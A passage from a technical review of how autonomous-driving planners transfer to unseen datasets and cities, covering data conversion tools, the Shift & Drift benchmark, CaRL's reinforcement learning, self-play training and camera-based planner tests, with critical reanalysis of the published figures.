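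Canevaro and colleagues made one of the few measurements related to driving style by replaying human drivers' recorded paths and scoring them with nuPlan's closed-loop formula. In non-reactive traffic, the humans scored 96 on Val14. On the converted drone scenes, they scored only about 65 under nuPlan's default limits, mainly because the formula penalised manoeuvres that the researchers judged safe.

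They therefore relaxed several limits for the drone scenes. They lowered the minimum time to collision from 1.0 to 0.5 seconds, and raised the permitted distance outside the drivable area from 0.3 to 3 metres and the braking limit from 4.05 to 6 m/s². The human score then rose to about 90. The change makes sense for crowded streets, but a planner's scores on these scenes and on Val14 now use different standards.

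The difference between 96 and 65 can't be read as a measure of German driving style, because the sample includes San Francisco and drivers anywhere might leave smaller margins in a crowded shared space. The conversion may also contribute. Canevaro and colleagues went from 12.5 to 20 positions per second by drawing straight lines between the recorded ones, which can turn a smooth change of speed into a series of small jumps that look like harsher acceleration. Isolating style would require comparing drivers from different places on similar roads in similar traffic.

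### How conversion tools work

Researchers who want to use several datasets first have to put them into a common format. ScenarioNet converts tracks and maps and loads them into a driving simulator called MetaDrive. For a single 20-second nuPlan scene, the process runs as follows:

1. A converter written for nuPlan reads the map, road users and traffic lights using nuPlan's own software.
2. It rewrites each lane as a centreline, an outline and a list of connected lanes.
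3. It gathers each road user's positions, headings and velocities into one series, and marks the moments when that road user is missing from the data.
4. It links each traffic light to the lane it controls and lists the light's state over time.
5. It adds the source dataset, the time step, the coordinate system and summary figures such as the distance the ego vehicle moved.
6. A check removes scenes that the simulator cannot load, and researchers can add filters of their own.
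7. MetaDrive rebuilds the scene and either replays the other vehicles or lets them brake for obstacles.

trajdata does more to align the numbers. It converts measurements to metres and seconds, fills gaps in a track with straight lines, and can resample every dataset to the same rate. Suppose a car moves 0.8 metres between two positions recorded 0.08 seconds apart. To estimate its position after 0.05 seconds, the software places it five-eighths of the way along, at 0.5 metres. If the dataset has no speeds, trajdata calculates them from the positions, which here gives 10 m/s.

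trajdata can then describe the scene from one road user's point of view. If the ego vehicle is heading north and another car is 20 metres north of it, the other car's position becomes "20 metres ahead, 0 metres to the side". The same situation in Munich produces the same numbers, wherever the two cities lie on their original maps.

This processing can also magnify errors. If one of two positions recorded 0.1 seconds apart is wrong by 10 centimetres, the calculated speed can be wrong by 1 m/s. Ivanovic and colleagues warn that calculating motion this way somewhat exaggerates the range of accelerations.

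*StandardE2E* (Konev, 2026) provides a similar tool for camera and lidar data, covering six datasets including NAVSIM. For each frame, dataset-specific code puts the images, laser points, map and other data into standard fields. The tool then applies any further steps the researcher has selected, such as joining the camera images into a panorama, and saves the result as one file. After processing all the frames, it can work out the car's past and future path from its positions in neighbouring frames.

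Cameras can still differ between datasets that share an image format. For example, a panorama from cameras mounted higher on a car shows the street from a different angle. When a dataset lacks a type of sensor data, StandardE2E fills the slot with zeros and adds a marker. This lets one planner train on all six datasets, but the pattern of missing data could also make it easy for the planner to identify the dataset and learn behaviour specific to it.

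### What conversion leaves unchanged

Conversion can remove differences in units, sampling rates, coordinates and file formats, but it cannot make drivers behave alike, add pedestrians the original sensors missed or correct errors in the recorded traffic lights. Li and colleagues plotted how a neural network represented converted Waymo and nuPlan scenes and still found a small gap between the two sets, which they attribute mainly to different road layouts. Feng and colleagues suspected that differences in label errors would also survive conversion, so they ran a separate comparison of cities within nuPlan.

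Conversion also involves choosing which scenes to keep. A drone recording has no ego vehicle, so Canevaro and colleagues had to select one. They divided the recordings into overlapping 18-second windows and accepted any car that exceeded 1 m/s and never overlapped another road user. One window could therefore produce several scenes with the same traffic, so the 1,182 scenes are not all independent.

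They then replayed each human driver's path in nuPlan's simulator and discarded the scene if the driver caused a collision, left the drivable area or made too little progress. A person inspected the rest. These filters remove faulty conversions, but they may also remove real local behaviour, such as driving onto a pavement to pass an obstruction. *G2DP* (2026) reports a different conversion of DeepScenario recordings that removed scenes beginning with a collision or off the road and kept 411. The same planner may therefore get different results on the two conversions.

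### Why counts do not identify the cause of a failure

Counts can show that two datasets differ, but even a large difference may not affect a planner. For example, nuPlan and Waymo differ greatly in their cone labels, but this has no direct effect on a planner that does not take cones as input.

Datasets can also differ in ways that greatly affect a planner's performance but don't change summary statistics. If every Boston scene were flipped left to right, the numbers of vehicles and pedestrians, their speeds and the distances between them would stay the same. But traffic would keep left, so a planner trained on the original scenes could drive into the oncoming lane.

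Real driving datasets usually differ in several ways at once. Boston and Singapore differ in the side of the road, the amount of traffic, the gaps and the speeds, so any of these could explain a lower score. Diehl and colleagues suggest that Singapore's emptier scenes encourage shortcut learning, because a car's past motion predicts its next move especially well when few other road users are nearby. Their counts are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. One test would be to train planners on equally large sets of Singapore scenes that differ in traffic density but have similar roads and speeds. If the explanation is right, planners trained on the busier scenes should rely less on past motion.

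## Closed-loop tests of object-level planners on unseen datasets

Differences between datasets matter only if they change how a planner drives, which a closed-loop test in the new scenes measures directly. The 2024 test interPlan put planners through 80 hand-made scenarios of rare situations, but like nuPlan, it covered only the United States and Singapore. Shift & Drift, a much larger benchmark that Canevaro and colleagues published in July 2026, tests planners developed on nuPlan in four German cities and San Francisco. A separate part tests how well the planners drive despite random errors in steering and acceleration.

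### From drone recordings to nuPlan scenes

The drone recordings came with maps in OpenDRIVE, a standard format for describing roads. Conversion software extracted lane boundaries, centrelines and speed limits from these maps, located intersections by finding overlapping lanes, and aligned the maps with the recorded vehicles. The planner receives the first three seconds of each 18-second scene as past motion and drives the other 15 seconds, the length of an ordinary nuPlan simulation. During the final manual check, the reviewer also corrected the route where the software had assigned the wrong road sections.

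The finished set has 1,182 scenes: 490 from Sindelfingen, 206 from Stuttgart, 205 from Munich, 180 from San Francisco and 101 from Berlin. Traffic keeps right in all five cities, as it does in three of nuPlan's four, so a change in driving side cannot explain poor results on this set.

### Five planners in five new cities

Five planners drove these scenes without further training. PLUTO ran in its hybrid form, in which an imitation network proposes trajectories and a rule-based module like PDM-Closed's chooses among them. The table gives closed-loop scores in non-reactive traffic. Its last two columns give the share of new scenes in which the planner covered less than 20% of the human driver's distance and the share in which it caused a collision.

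| Planner | Method | Val14 score | Score on new scenes | Too little progress | At-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.84 | 48.07 | 33% | 11% |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.27 | 34.00 | 48% | 14% |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.88 | 36.74 | 47% | 11% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.87 | 37.49 | 37% | 21% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.87 | 72.57 | 9% | 11% |
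| Human path, replayed | | 96.39 | 90.71 | 0.2% | 0% |

The best and worst planners are fewer than ten points apart on Val14 but almost 39 points apart on the new scenes. Every planner except CaRL lost more than 44 points from Val14 to the new scenes.

Most of the lost points come from cars that barely moved. A scene scores zero if the car makes too little progress. PlanTF failed this condition in 48% of scenes, so it could not have scored above 52 however well it drove in the others. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests on Val14, each of these planners failed it in at most about 1% of scenes.

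Collisions also became more common, including for the two planners with the best safety records. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, PDM-Closed caused a collision in about 2% of Val14 scenes and CaRL in about 3%. On the new scenes, both caused collisions in 11%. Canevaro and colleagues describe PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, as losing progress "without compromising safety", which is true only in comparison with the other planners. The equal collision rates also overstate PDM-Closed's safety relative to CaRL's. PDM-Closed covered on average 50% of the human's distance and CaRL covered 83%, so CaRL had far more opportunity to hit something.

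Diffusion Planner collided most often of the five planners, in 21% of scenes. Canevaro and colleagues say that imitation planners fail unsafely while rule-based planners fail cautiously. Diffusion Planner fits that description, but PLUTO had almost the same collision rate as the rule-based PDM-Closed, and PlanTF's was only three percentage points higher. All three imitation planners failed more often by standing still than by colliding.

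Individual scenes show how the planners fail:

- In a right turn across a busy pedestrian crossing, Diffusion Planner and PDM-Closed drove on and hit someone. PLUTO and CaRL gave way, and PlanTF never committed to the turn.
- Where parked vehicles blocked the lane, most planners stayed behind them, while CaRL used the opposite lane to pass. PDM-Closed considers only paths within a metre of its lane's centreline, so it cannot make a manoeuvre like this.
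- Diffusion Planner stopped on an empty road for no apparent reason.
- None of the five predicted a bus's movement well, and all of them failed in the most crowded scene.

### Scoring rules, simulated traffic and the mix of cities

The test used looser scoring limits, without which even human drivers scored only about 65. These limits raise scores, so they cannot have caused the drop, but they may have affected the ranking. Among other changes, the researchers let a car drive 10 metres against traffic, rather than 6, before its score falls to zero. This helps a planner that swings into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. Even under the looser limit, CaRL had the lowest sub-score for driving direction of the five planners (97.0 out of 100), so some of its lead may depend on the change. Scores for all five under both sets of limits would show whether it does.

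Making the simulated traffic react to the ego vehicle had a larger effect. It raised PLUTO's score on the new scenes from 36.74 to 63.03, PlanTF's from 34.00 to 49.44 and Diffusion Planner's from 37.49 to 49.39. PDM-Closed gained only two points and CaRL lost two. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that reactive vehicles leave PLUTO more room. The sub-scores suggest that this room mainly helps PLUTO make progress, since its collision rate hardly changed but the share of scenes in which it made too little progress fell from 47% to 17%. A large part of PLUTO's loss in non-reactive traffic therefore comes from how it handles replayed vehicles that never give way. Even in reactive traffic, PLUTO scored 29 points below its Val14 score of 92.06.

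Reactive traffic also lowers the score that human driving receives. The replayed human path scored only 71.63, mainly because simulated vehicles collided with it, and CaRL came within two points of that. A score of 70 in this setting is therefore much closer to human driving than it appears.

Sindelfingen, with 41% of the scenes, has a disproportionate effect on the averages in non-reactive traffic. PDM-Closed scored 27 there and CaRL 74, while in Munich they scored 57.0 and 57.6. Leaving out Sindelfingen raises PDM-Closed's average to about 63 and puts CaRL's at 72, which cuts the gap between them from 24.5 points to 9. PLUTO and Diffusion Planner have nearly equal averages over all the scenes, but without Sindelfingen PLUTO averages 54 and Diffusion Planner 29.

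San Francisco provides a check on the idea that the planners failed because the roads were foreign. It is an American city, and three of the four cities in nuPlan are American. PDM-Closed and CaRL did much better there than in Germany, with scores of 78 and 86, but the imitation planners still did badly:

| Planner | Val14 | San Francisco, non-reactive | San Francisco, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
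| PlanTF | 84.27 | 40.28 | 68.90 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 59.53 | 88.28 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 36.80 | 59.00 |

German roads and driving habits therefore cannot be the whole cause. Drones recorded both the San Francisco and the German scenes, the same software converted them, and the researchers chose the recording sites for a dataset with many pedestrians and cyclists. Testing planners on drone recordings from Boston or Pittsburgh, where they had trained, converted in the same way, would help separate these causes. If the planners also failed there, the crowded sites or the conversion would be a more likely explanation than the move to a new city. Canevaro and colleagues leave the separate effects of road layout, crowding and local driving habits to future work.

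### How CaRL learns to drive

CaRL's training method is important because CaRL lost less performance. Its input is an image of the scene from above, covering 78 metres ahead, 50 metres behind and 64 metres to either side. The image shows the road, the route, lane markings and other road users, with brighter colours for faster vehicles. CaRL also receives a few numbers, such as the car's speed and steering angle. Its network is small, with two million parameters, and outputs acceleration and steering commands directly instead of a path for a controller to follow.

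Jaeger and colleagues train it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in a repeating cycle:

1. The program runs hundreds of nuPlan simulations in parallel. They start from 269,075 recorded scenes in the training set, half of the time with reactive traffic and half with non-reactive traffic.
2. Every tenth of a second, the network gives a probability distribution over possible accelerations and another over possible steering commands. The program draws one of each at random, so the car sometimes makes mistakes and has to continue from wherever they take it.
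3. The simulator moves the car and calculates a reward.
4. After 32 steps in each simulation, PPO compares the results with the rewards that a second network had predicted. It makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much the network can change at once.
5. The program discards these samples and collects new ones with the updated network.

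The reward for one step is:

reward = share of the route completed in this step × penalty factors − collision penalty

The factors are 1 for faultless driving and smaller when the car speeds, drives uncomfortably, gets too close to others or strays from its lane. A collision or a departure from the drivable area ends the simulation, and the car earns nothing more. For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues added a bonus for every step the car survives. Without it, the car drove aggressively to finish its route, after which crashing no longer reduced its reward. In the combined reward, surviving all 15 seconds is worth 60 points and completing the route without faults is worth 40. A car that stays safely stopped for the whole scene gets 60, one that crashes halfway through both the scene and the route gets about 50, and one that completes the route without faults gets 100.

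This standard version of CaRL scored 91.3 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic. The scores of 93.87 and 93.12 that Canevaro and colleagues list match a second version, which Jaeger and colleagues tuned for nuPlan. This version's reward combines progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort with the same 5:5:4:2 weights as nuPlan's score. This version also trained for twice as long, on a billion steps, equivalent to about 28,000 hours of driving. Jaeger and colleagues don't recommend its reward for general use. In early experiments in the CARLA simulator, the reward made the planner worse, because a stationary car earns full marks for speed-limit compliance, comfort and time to collision.

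CaRL therefore learned from a reward very close to the test score, while the imitation planners learned to match human paths. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of CaRL's advantage. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because PDM-Closed also chooses its trajectories with a close copy of the nuPlan score and still fell to 48. But PDM-Closed can choose among only fifteen candidates, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of CaRL's greater freedom of movement.

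Unlike the imitation planners, CaRL also practised recovering from its own errors, trained in both kinds of traffic and controlled the car directly. Direct control matters little for the size of the gap. On Val14, the human path scored 93.5 when nuPlan's standard controller followed it and 96.4 when the simulator reproduced it exactly. Shift & Drift includes only one reinforcement learning planner, so its results cannot show which of these features matter most. Training the same network on the same scenes, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning, would give a clearer answer.

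### Random errors in steering and acceleration

The second part of Shift & Drift disturbs how the car carries out its commands. In theory, small errors that push an imitation planner into situations unlike those in its training data can compound quickly, so these disturbances should worsen its driving even in cities it was trained on.

Canevaro and colleagues use two kinds of noise, each at three strengths. The first is jitter, which adds an independent random error to the acceleration and the steering rate at every step. At the highest strength, the typical errors are 1.5 m/s² and 0.3 radians per second. The second is drift, in which an error persists and fades gradually, as a crosswind or a misaligned wheel might cause. With ten steps a second, it follows this rule:

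next error = 0.8 × current error + 0.32 × σ × random number

Here σ sets the strength, and the random number comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An error fades to about a third of its size in half a second. At the same σ, drift errors are typically about half as large as jitter errors, but they push the car in one direction for several steps in a row.

At the highest strength, drift lowered scores more than jitter did, even though its errors were smaller. On Val14 in non-reactive traffic, strong jitter lowered Diffusion Planner's score from 89.9 to 63.4, and strong drift lowered it to 52.9. In one example, Diffusion Planner left the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed centred. The table gives the results for strong drift in non-reactive traffic, averaged over three runs with different random errors.

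| Planner | Val14, without and with drift | Loss | New scenes, without and with drift | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 → 70.45 | 24% | 48.07 → 40.93 | 15% |
| PlanTF | 84.27 → 42.69 | 49% | 34.00 → 23.07 | 32% |
| PLUTO | 92.88 → 63.39 | 32% | 36.74 → 29.77 | 19% |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 → 52.90 | 41% | 37.49 → 30.03 | 20% |
| CaRL | 93.87 → 87.08 | 7% | 72.57 → 68.63 | 5% |

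The Val14 results fit the theory well. The three planners that learned by imitation lost the most performance, even though they were trained with shifted starting positions or similar corrections. CaRL lost the least, probably in part because it had already been trained with random variation in acceleration and steering.

Noise lowers the planners' scores further in new cities, but the table does not support Canevaro and colleagues' additional claim that it "compounds the generalization challenge non-additively", meaning that the two problems make each other worse. Every planner lost fewer points to strong drift on the new scenes than on Val14, and a smaller percentage of its score. The same is true of strong jitter, and of both kinds of noise in reactive traffic. CaRL is a partial exception at the lower strengths. The weakest drift lowered its score by 2.1 points on the new scenes and 0.7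 on Val14, though both losses are small.

The most likely reason for the smaller losses is that scores had less room to fall. A scene that already scores zero cannot get worse, and steering errors have no effect on a stationary car. The looser limits also let a car drift farther off the drivable area before it loses points. To test whether noise and new places compound each other's effects, researchers could look only at scenes that a planner completes without noise and score both datasets by the same limits.

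### Training against copies of the same planner

CaRL still takes its training scenes from nuPlan. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) trained a planner without any recorded driving. It used self-play, in which copies of one network control all the road users and learn from their encounters with each other.

Their simulator, Gigaflow, places up to 150 road users on one of eight CARLA town maps, which have 136 km of road in total. It stretches, skews and mirrors these maps to create 128 versions. Each road user has to reach a series of destinations. The reward favours reaching them and staying in lane, and penalises collisions, running red lights and harsh movements. The simulator randomly varies the weights of these terms for each road user, and the network receives only the weights for the road user it controls. Some cars therefore drive cautiously,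 others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic, so the planner has to cope with behaviour it cannot predict. The simulator also adds noise to the vehicles' movements and hides some road users from each other.

Training covered 1.6 billion km, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers then tested the network on three benchmarks without retraining it:

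| Benchmark | Self-play planner | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan Val14, reactive traffic (score) | 93.8 | 92.1 for PDM-Hybrid, a relative of PDM-Closed |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes (score) | 92 | 83 for a rule-based expert |
| Waymax (scenes with a collision) | 0.43% | 4.59% for an imitation planner |

The nuPlan result is the most informative about transfer because the planner never trained on nuPlan's maps or traffic, yet slightly outscored the tuned CaRL, which had trained on both and scored 93.1 in reactive traffic. Val14 also includes scenes from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The mirrored maps probably helped there, since mirroring a town with right-hand traffic produces left-hand traffic. Of the planner's 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor errors, four to pedestrians who walked into the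 car and two to other vehicles running red lights. They report no score for nuPlan's non-reactive traffic, the setting that gave PLUTO and the other imitation planners the most trouble on the drone scenes.

The other two benchmarks are weaker evidence. The researchers made the training maps from the towns used in the CARLA tests, so the roads are not wholly new. Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, needs routes that were not publicly available, so the researchers used the end of the human driver's path as the destination. Jaeger and colleagues object that this can reveal which lane the human chose. They also note that someone has to choose the weights that set the planner's driving style when it is deployed, and that CaRL reached nearly the same nuPlan score with a thousandth of the samples. The sample counts are only loosely comparable, because a self-play simulation produces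 a separate sample for every road user at every step.

A planner trained only with copies of itself may also develop habits that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main challenges for using self-play on real roads, because such a planner may be unpredictable and unable to coordinate safely with people. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' own results give this concern some support. In a Waymo test of how closely simulated road users resemble real ones, their planner scored 0.62 overall, compared with 0.72 for the recorded humans and 0.66 for the best imitation model. On speed alone, it scored 0.26, compared with 0.56 for the humans. The nuPlan and Waymax tests would not reveal problems in coordinating with people, because the other vehicles in them follow simple formulas.

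The later paper *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) suggests that self-play needs a variety of roads. In tests with traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a planner trained on 10 maps scored 0.30 out of 1 and caused collisions in 43% of scenes. With 1,000 maps it scored 0.84 and caused collisions in 6%, and with 50,000 maps it scored 0.89 and caused them in 4%, so most of the benefit came from the first thousand maps. Adding human driving data helped less than adding maps. With 10 maps, 30 minutes of human driving raised the score from 0.30 to 0.43, while three hours raised it only to 0.37.

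### Transfer between nuPlan and Waymo

None of the tests so far includes the same planner trained on the target dataset, so they cannot separate the performance lost in transfer from the difficulty of the new scenes. Keswani and Bhattacharyya made this comparison for reinforcement learning in December 2025. They trained agents on 5,000 scenes from Waymo and others on 5,000 from nuPlan's Boston recordings, then tested both groups on 1,000 separate scenes from each dataset.

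The study used five "safe" reinforcement learning algorithms, which maximise a reward while trying to keep a separate safety cost below a limit. The cost increases when the car hits something or leaves the road. The study also trained a second version of each agent, with an added network that estimates how soon the next collision or road departure will happen and passes the estimate to the planner. That makes ten agents per training set. All of them receive simulated lidar distances and ten points along the route ahead, so they have to get through traffic but don't have to choose the route.

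The table averages the published results over the ten agents.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reached destination | Left the road | Safety cost per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | nuPlan | 75% | 18.5% | 2.60 |
| Waymo | nuPlan | 68% | 11.8% | 3.25 |
| Waymo | Waymo | 85% | 18.3% | 1.69 |
| nuPlan | Waymo | 72% | 30.0% | 3.44 |

On Waymo's scenes, the agents trained on nuPlan reached their destination 13 percentage points less often than those trained on Waymo, and their safety cost was twice as high. On nuPlan's scenes, the agents trained on Waymo reached their destination only seven points less often than those trained on nuPlan, and they left the road less often. Their safety cost was higher, but much of the difference comes from a single agent with a cost of 9.70. Without that agent's algorithm, the two groups' average costs on nuPlan are about equal.

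Even locally trained agents reached their destination less often on nuPlan (75%) than on Waymo (85%). Only a comparison with locally trained agents on the same dataset takes this difference into account. The Waymo agents appear to transfer worse if each group is compared with its own success rate on its training dataset. Their rate fell from 85% on Waymo to 68% on nuPlan, while the nuPlan agents' rate fell only from 75% on nuPlan to 72% on Waymo.

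Several agents trained on Waymo did better on nuPlan than their counterparts trained on nuPlan. The clearest example is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the planner's behaviour. With the added safety network, the CPO agent trained on Waymo reached its destination in 83% of nuPlan scenes at a cost of 0.86, compared with 78% and 1.33 for the one trained on nuPlan. Without the network, both CPO agents had a 79% success rate, but the Waymo agent had the lower cost. Two other Waymo agents had higher success rates than their nuPlan counterparts, and six had lower ones.

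The results vary too much between algorithms to rank them reliably. On Waymo, one agent trained on nuPlan reached its destination more often than its Waymo-trained counterpart (90% against 82%) but had nearly three times the safety cost. Adding the safety network improved some transferred agents and harmed others, raising one agent's success rate on Waymo from 42% to 69% and lowering another's on nuPlan from 75% to 56%. Safety cost also varies widely between scenes, with a standard deviation of 2.95 around the CPO agent's average of 0.86. The significance tests compare agents with and without the safety network, not agents from different training datasets. The researchers trained with four random seeds, but the published spreads are across scenes and don't measure how much the results would change if the agents were retrained.

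Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute the asymmetry to Waymo's greater diversity, citing its higher vehicle counts, longer drives and more frequent intersections. Their Waymo scenes also come from a dataset covering six cities, whereas their nuPlan scenes all come from Boston, which has more pedestrians. Training on 5,000 scenes spread over all four nuPlan cities would show whether the number of cities matters more than the amount of traffic in each scene.

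## Tests of camera-based planners in unseen cities and on unseen camera layouts

Camera-based planners also have to handle changes in how streets look and where the cameras are mounted. Most tests of these planners are open-loop, unlike the tests of object-level planners on new datasets.

### Training in one city and testing in another

In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (March 2026), Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues trained planners on recordings from a single city and tested them in others. For their open-loop tests they used nuScenes, with 2.12 hours of training data from Boston and 1.68 hours from Singapore.

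The planner, LAW, uses images from six cameras to plan a path for the next three seconds. Its image backbone, the part of the network that extracts features for planning, was a Swin Transformer. The backbone had supervised pretraining, meaning it learned to classify labelled ImageNet photographs before it was trained on driving.

LAW trained in Boston produced plans there that were on average 0.60 m from the human path, and 0.32% of them led to a collision. In Singapore, the same planner's plans were on average 5.86 m from the human path, and 6.19% led to a collision. A version trained in Singapore had an average error of 0.87 m and a collision rate of 0.58% there, so harder scenes explain little of the loss.

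A wrong speed fits the size of the errors better than left-hand traffic does. If each figure averages the errors at half-second steps up to its horizon, a common convention on nuScenes, a plan that is 4.7 m/s too fast or too slow would give errors of 3.5, 5.9 and 8.2 m at one, two and three seconds. These are close to the reported 3.55, 5.88 and 8.14 m. Left-hand traffic probably doesn't explain errors this large, because the error is already 3.55 m at one second and a car can't normally cross into the next lane that quickly.

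### Self-supervised pretraining

Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels because the training targets come from the images themselves. Naeinian and colleagues tried three methods. MAE hides parts of an image and trains the network to reconstruct the missing pixels. I-JEPA also hides parts of an image, but trains the network to predict their features instead of their pixels. DINOv2 trains the network to produce matching features for different crops of the same image.

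For each of the three methods, they pretrained a small network on nuScenes images, used it as LAW's backbone in place of the Swin Transformer, and trained the planner on one city. While training the planner, they froze the backbone in some runs and trained it further in others. They also tried backbones pretrained on ImageNet with the same three methods.

The error ratio measures transfer by dividing the error in the new city by the error in the training city. When trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, the Swin planner had a ratio of 9.77. With a frozen I-JEPA backbone pretrained on wide nuScenes images, the ratio was 1.20, and the collision rate was lower in Singapore (0.49%) than in Boston (0.65%).

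This planner's error in Singapore was 0.95 m, close to the 0.87 m of the Swin planner trained there, so the result isn't just a product of the ratio. But other results from the same experiment make it hard to attribute the result to the pretraining method. The table gives the average distance from the human path in metres.

| Backbone and pretraining | Boston → Boston | Boston → Singapore | Singapore → Singapore | Singapore → Boston |
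|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, supervised, ImageNet | 0.60 | 5.86 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| Large I-JEPA, ImageNet, frozen | 0.60 | 5.87 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Large I-JEPA, ImageNet, fine-tuned | 0.59 | 3.61 | 0.73 | 5.60 |
| Small I-JEPA, nuScenes, square images, frozen | 0.61 | 4.05 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Small I-JEPA, nuScenes, wide images, frozen | 0.79 | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet, fine-tuned | 2.38 | 3.50 | 3.69 | 3.80 |
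| Large network, no pretraining | Not reported | 3.64 | Not reported | 0.68 |

A planner's error ratio is lower when it does badly in the city where it was trained. The DINOv2 planner has a ratio of only 1.03 from Singapore to Boston because it was almost as far from the human path in Singapore as in Boston. The same effect lowers the wide-image I-JEPA planner's ratios, but by less. In Boston, where it was trained, its error was about a third higher than the Swin planner's, and its collision rate was twice as high. Dividing its Singapore results by the Swin planner's Boston results instead of its own raises the ratio from 1.20 to 1.6 for distance and from 0.75 to 1.5 for collisions.

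The same design did badly when trained on Singapore. It was 2.50 m off in Singapore itself, far worse than the Boston-trained version, and 3.50 m off in Boston. Switching from wide to square images nearly reversed the pattern, with a large error when the planner was trained on Boston and tested in Singapore, and a small one in the other direction. Ten of the twelve planners with nuScenes pretraining were between 3.5 and 4.1 m off from Boston to Singapore, and the two exceptions were both I-JEPA planners with wide images.

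A large network transferred well from Singapore to Boston without pretraining, reaching 0.68 m. Each result comes from a single training run, so a lucky or failed run could account for many of these differences.

The 1.20 ratio is also uncertain because the paper contains two figures for the planner's home error in Boston, 0.79 m and 1.38 m. Using 1.38 m would lower the ratio to 0.69, but that figure may be a copying error because it comes from a table that repeats several transfer results as home results.

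Finally, the backbone may have trained on images of Singapore before the zero-shot test. Naeinian and colleagues say they pretrained it on nuScenes driving sequences, which come from both Boston and Singapore, and they don't mention leaving out the test city. Unlabelled images don't show the human driver's planned path, but training on them could still make the new city's streets more familiar to the model. Repeating the test with a backbone pretrained only on Boston images would show how much this matters.

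### Which direction is harder?

Even on nuScenes, which direction of transfer between Boston and Singapore is harder depends on the planner, although Naeinian and colleagues conclude that Boston to Singapore is consistently harder. With the large I-JEPA backbone frozen, the error was much greater from Boston to Singapore, but with the backbone fine-tuned, it was greater from Singapore to Boston.

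On NAVSIM, training on Singapore transferred worst. The table gives scores out of 100 for TransFuser, the camera-and-lidar planner, with a supervised image backbone.

| Trained on | Hours of training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
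| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four cities | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

In Boston, the Singapore-trained planner scored 28 points lower than the Boston-trained one. The Boston-trained planner also scored slightly higher when both were tested in Singapore.

Comparing each planner's score in the other city with its score in the city it was trained on leads to the opposite conclusion. The Boston-trained planner scored 32 points lower in Singapore, while the Singapore-trained planner scored nearly five points higher in Boston. But Singapore's scenes are harder, and even the planner trained on all four cities scored only 59.9 there.

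The Las Vegas planner also trained on twelve times as much data as the Singapore planner, and it outscored the local planners in both Pittsburgh and Singapore. The Singapore planner scored 48.5 over the whole test set. The network without cameras scored 65.6 in the original NAVSIM tests, but it had trained on the full training set. A fair test of direction would use the same number of training hours from each city.

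Planners with self-supervised backbones give a better indication of the effect of left-hand traffic. Naeinian and colleagues trained twelve TransFuser variants on Singapore data after pretraining on nuScenes images. All twelve scored higher in Singapore than the supervised version did, but lower on average in the three American cities. One scored 58.2 in Singapore and 24.7 in Boston. We would expect this pattern if a change in traffic rules hurts performance. NAVSIM's original score has no term for driving direction, so it may understate the problem.

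Pretraining on nuScenes images helped most in Latent TransFuser, a version without lidar. A frozen MAE backbone raised its average score in unseen cities by three to five points, depending on the training city. When the planner was trained on Boston, its score rose by 6.1 points in Las Vegas, 5.8 in Pittsburgh and 3.9 in Singapore. nuScenes has no images from Las Vegas or Pittsburgh, so the gains there did not depend on pretraining with images of the target city. Driving images may not have been necessary either, since a larger MAE backbone pretrained on ImageNet averaged 58.3 in the three unseen cities, compared with 59.2 for the one pretrained on nuScenes and 54.0 for the supervised backbone.

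### From nuScenes to a German research car

In *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (October 2026), Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues trained planners on nuScenes and tested them without further training on FZI-AURA, a set of recordings from a research car in Germany. The country, car and cameras all differed from those in the training data. The test used 465 recordings of 20 seconds each, at different times of day and in different traffic densities.

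They first made the German data resemble nuScenes. They chose six cameras that matched the nuScenes positions, cropped the images so that the horizon and road appeared at a similar height to those in nuScenes, and expressed positions relative to the lidar's position on a nuScenes car. Small differences in the cameras' lenses and mounting remained.

| Planner | nuScenes: error, collisions | German recordings: error, collisions |
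|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive-S | 0.61 m, 0.08% | 4.22 m, 2.73% |
| Abouelazm and colleagues' planner | 0.71 m, 0.07% | 2.31 m, 0.68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Not reported | 1.48 m, 0.87% |

SparseDrive-S, an existing planner that outputs paths directly, deviated seven times as far from the human path on the German data as on nuScenes. That is comparable to the losses in the city tests, even though the planner had trained on right-hand traffic in Boston. The study includes no planner trained on the German data for comparison, so harder scenes may account for part of the increase.

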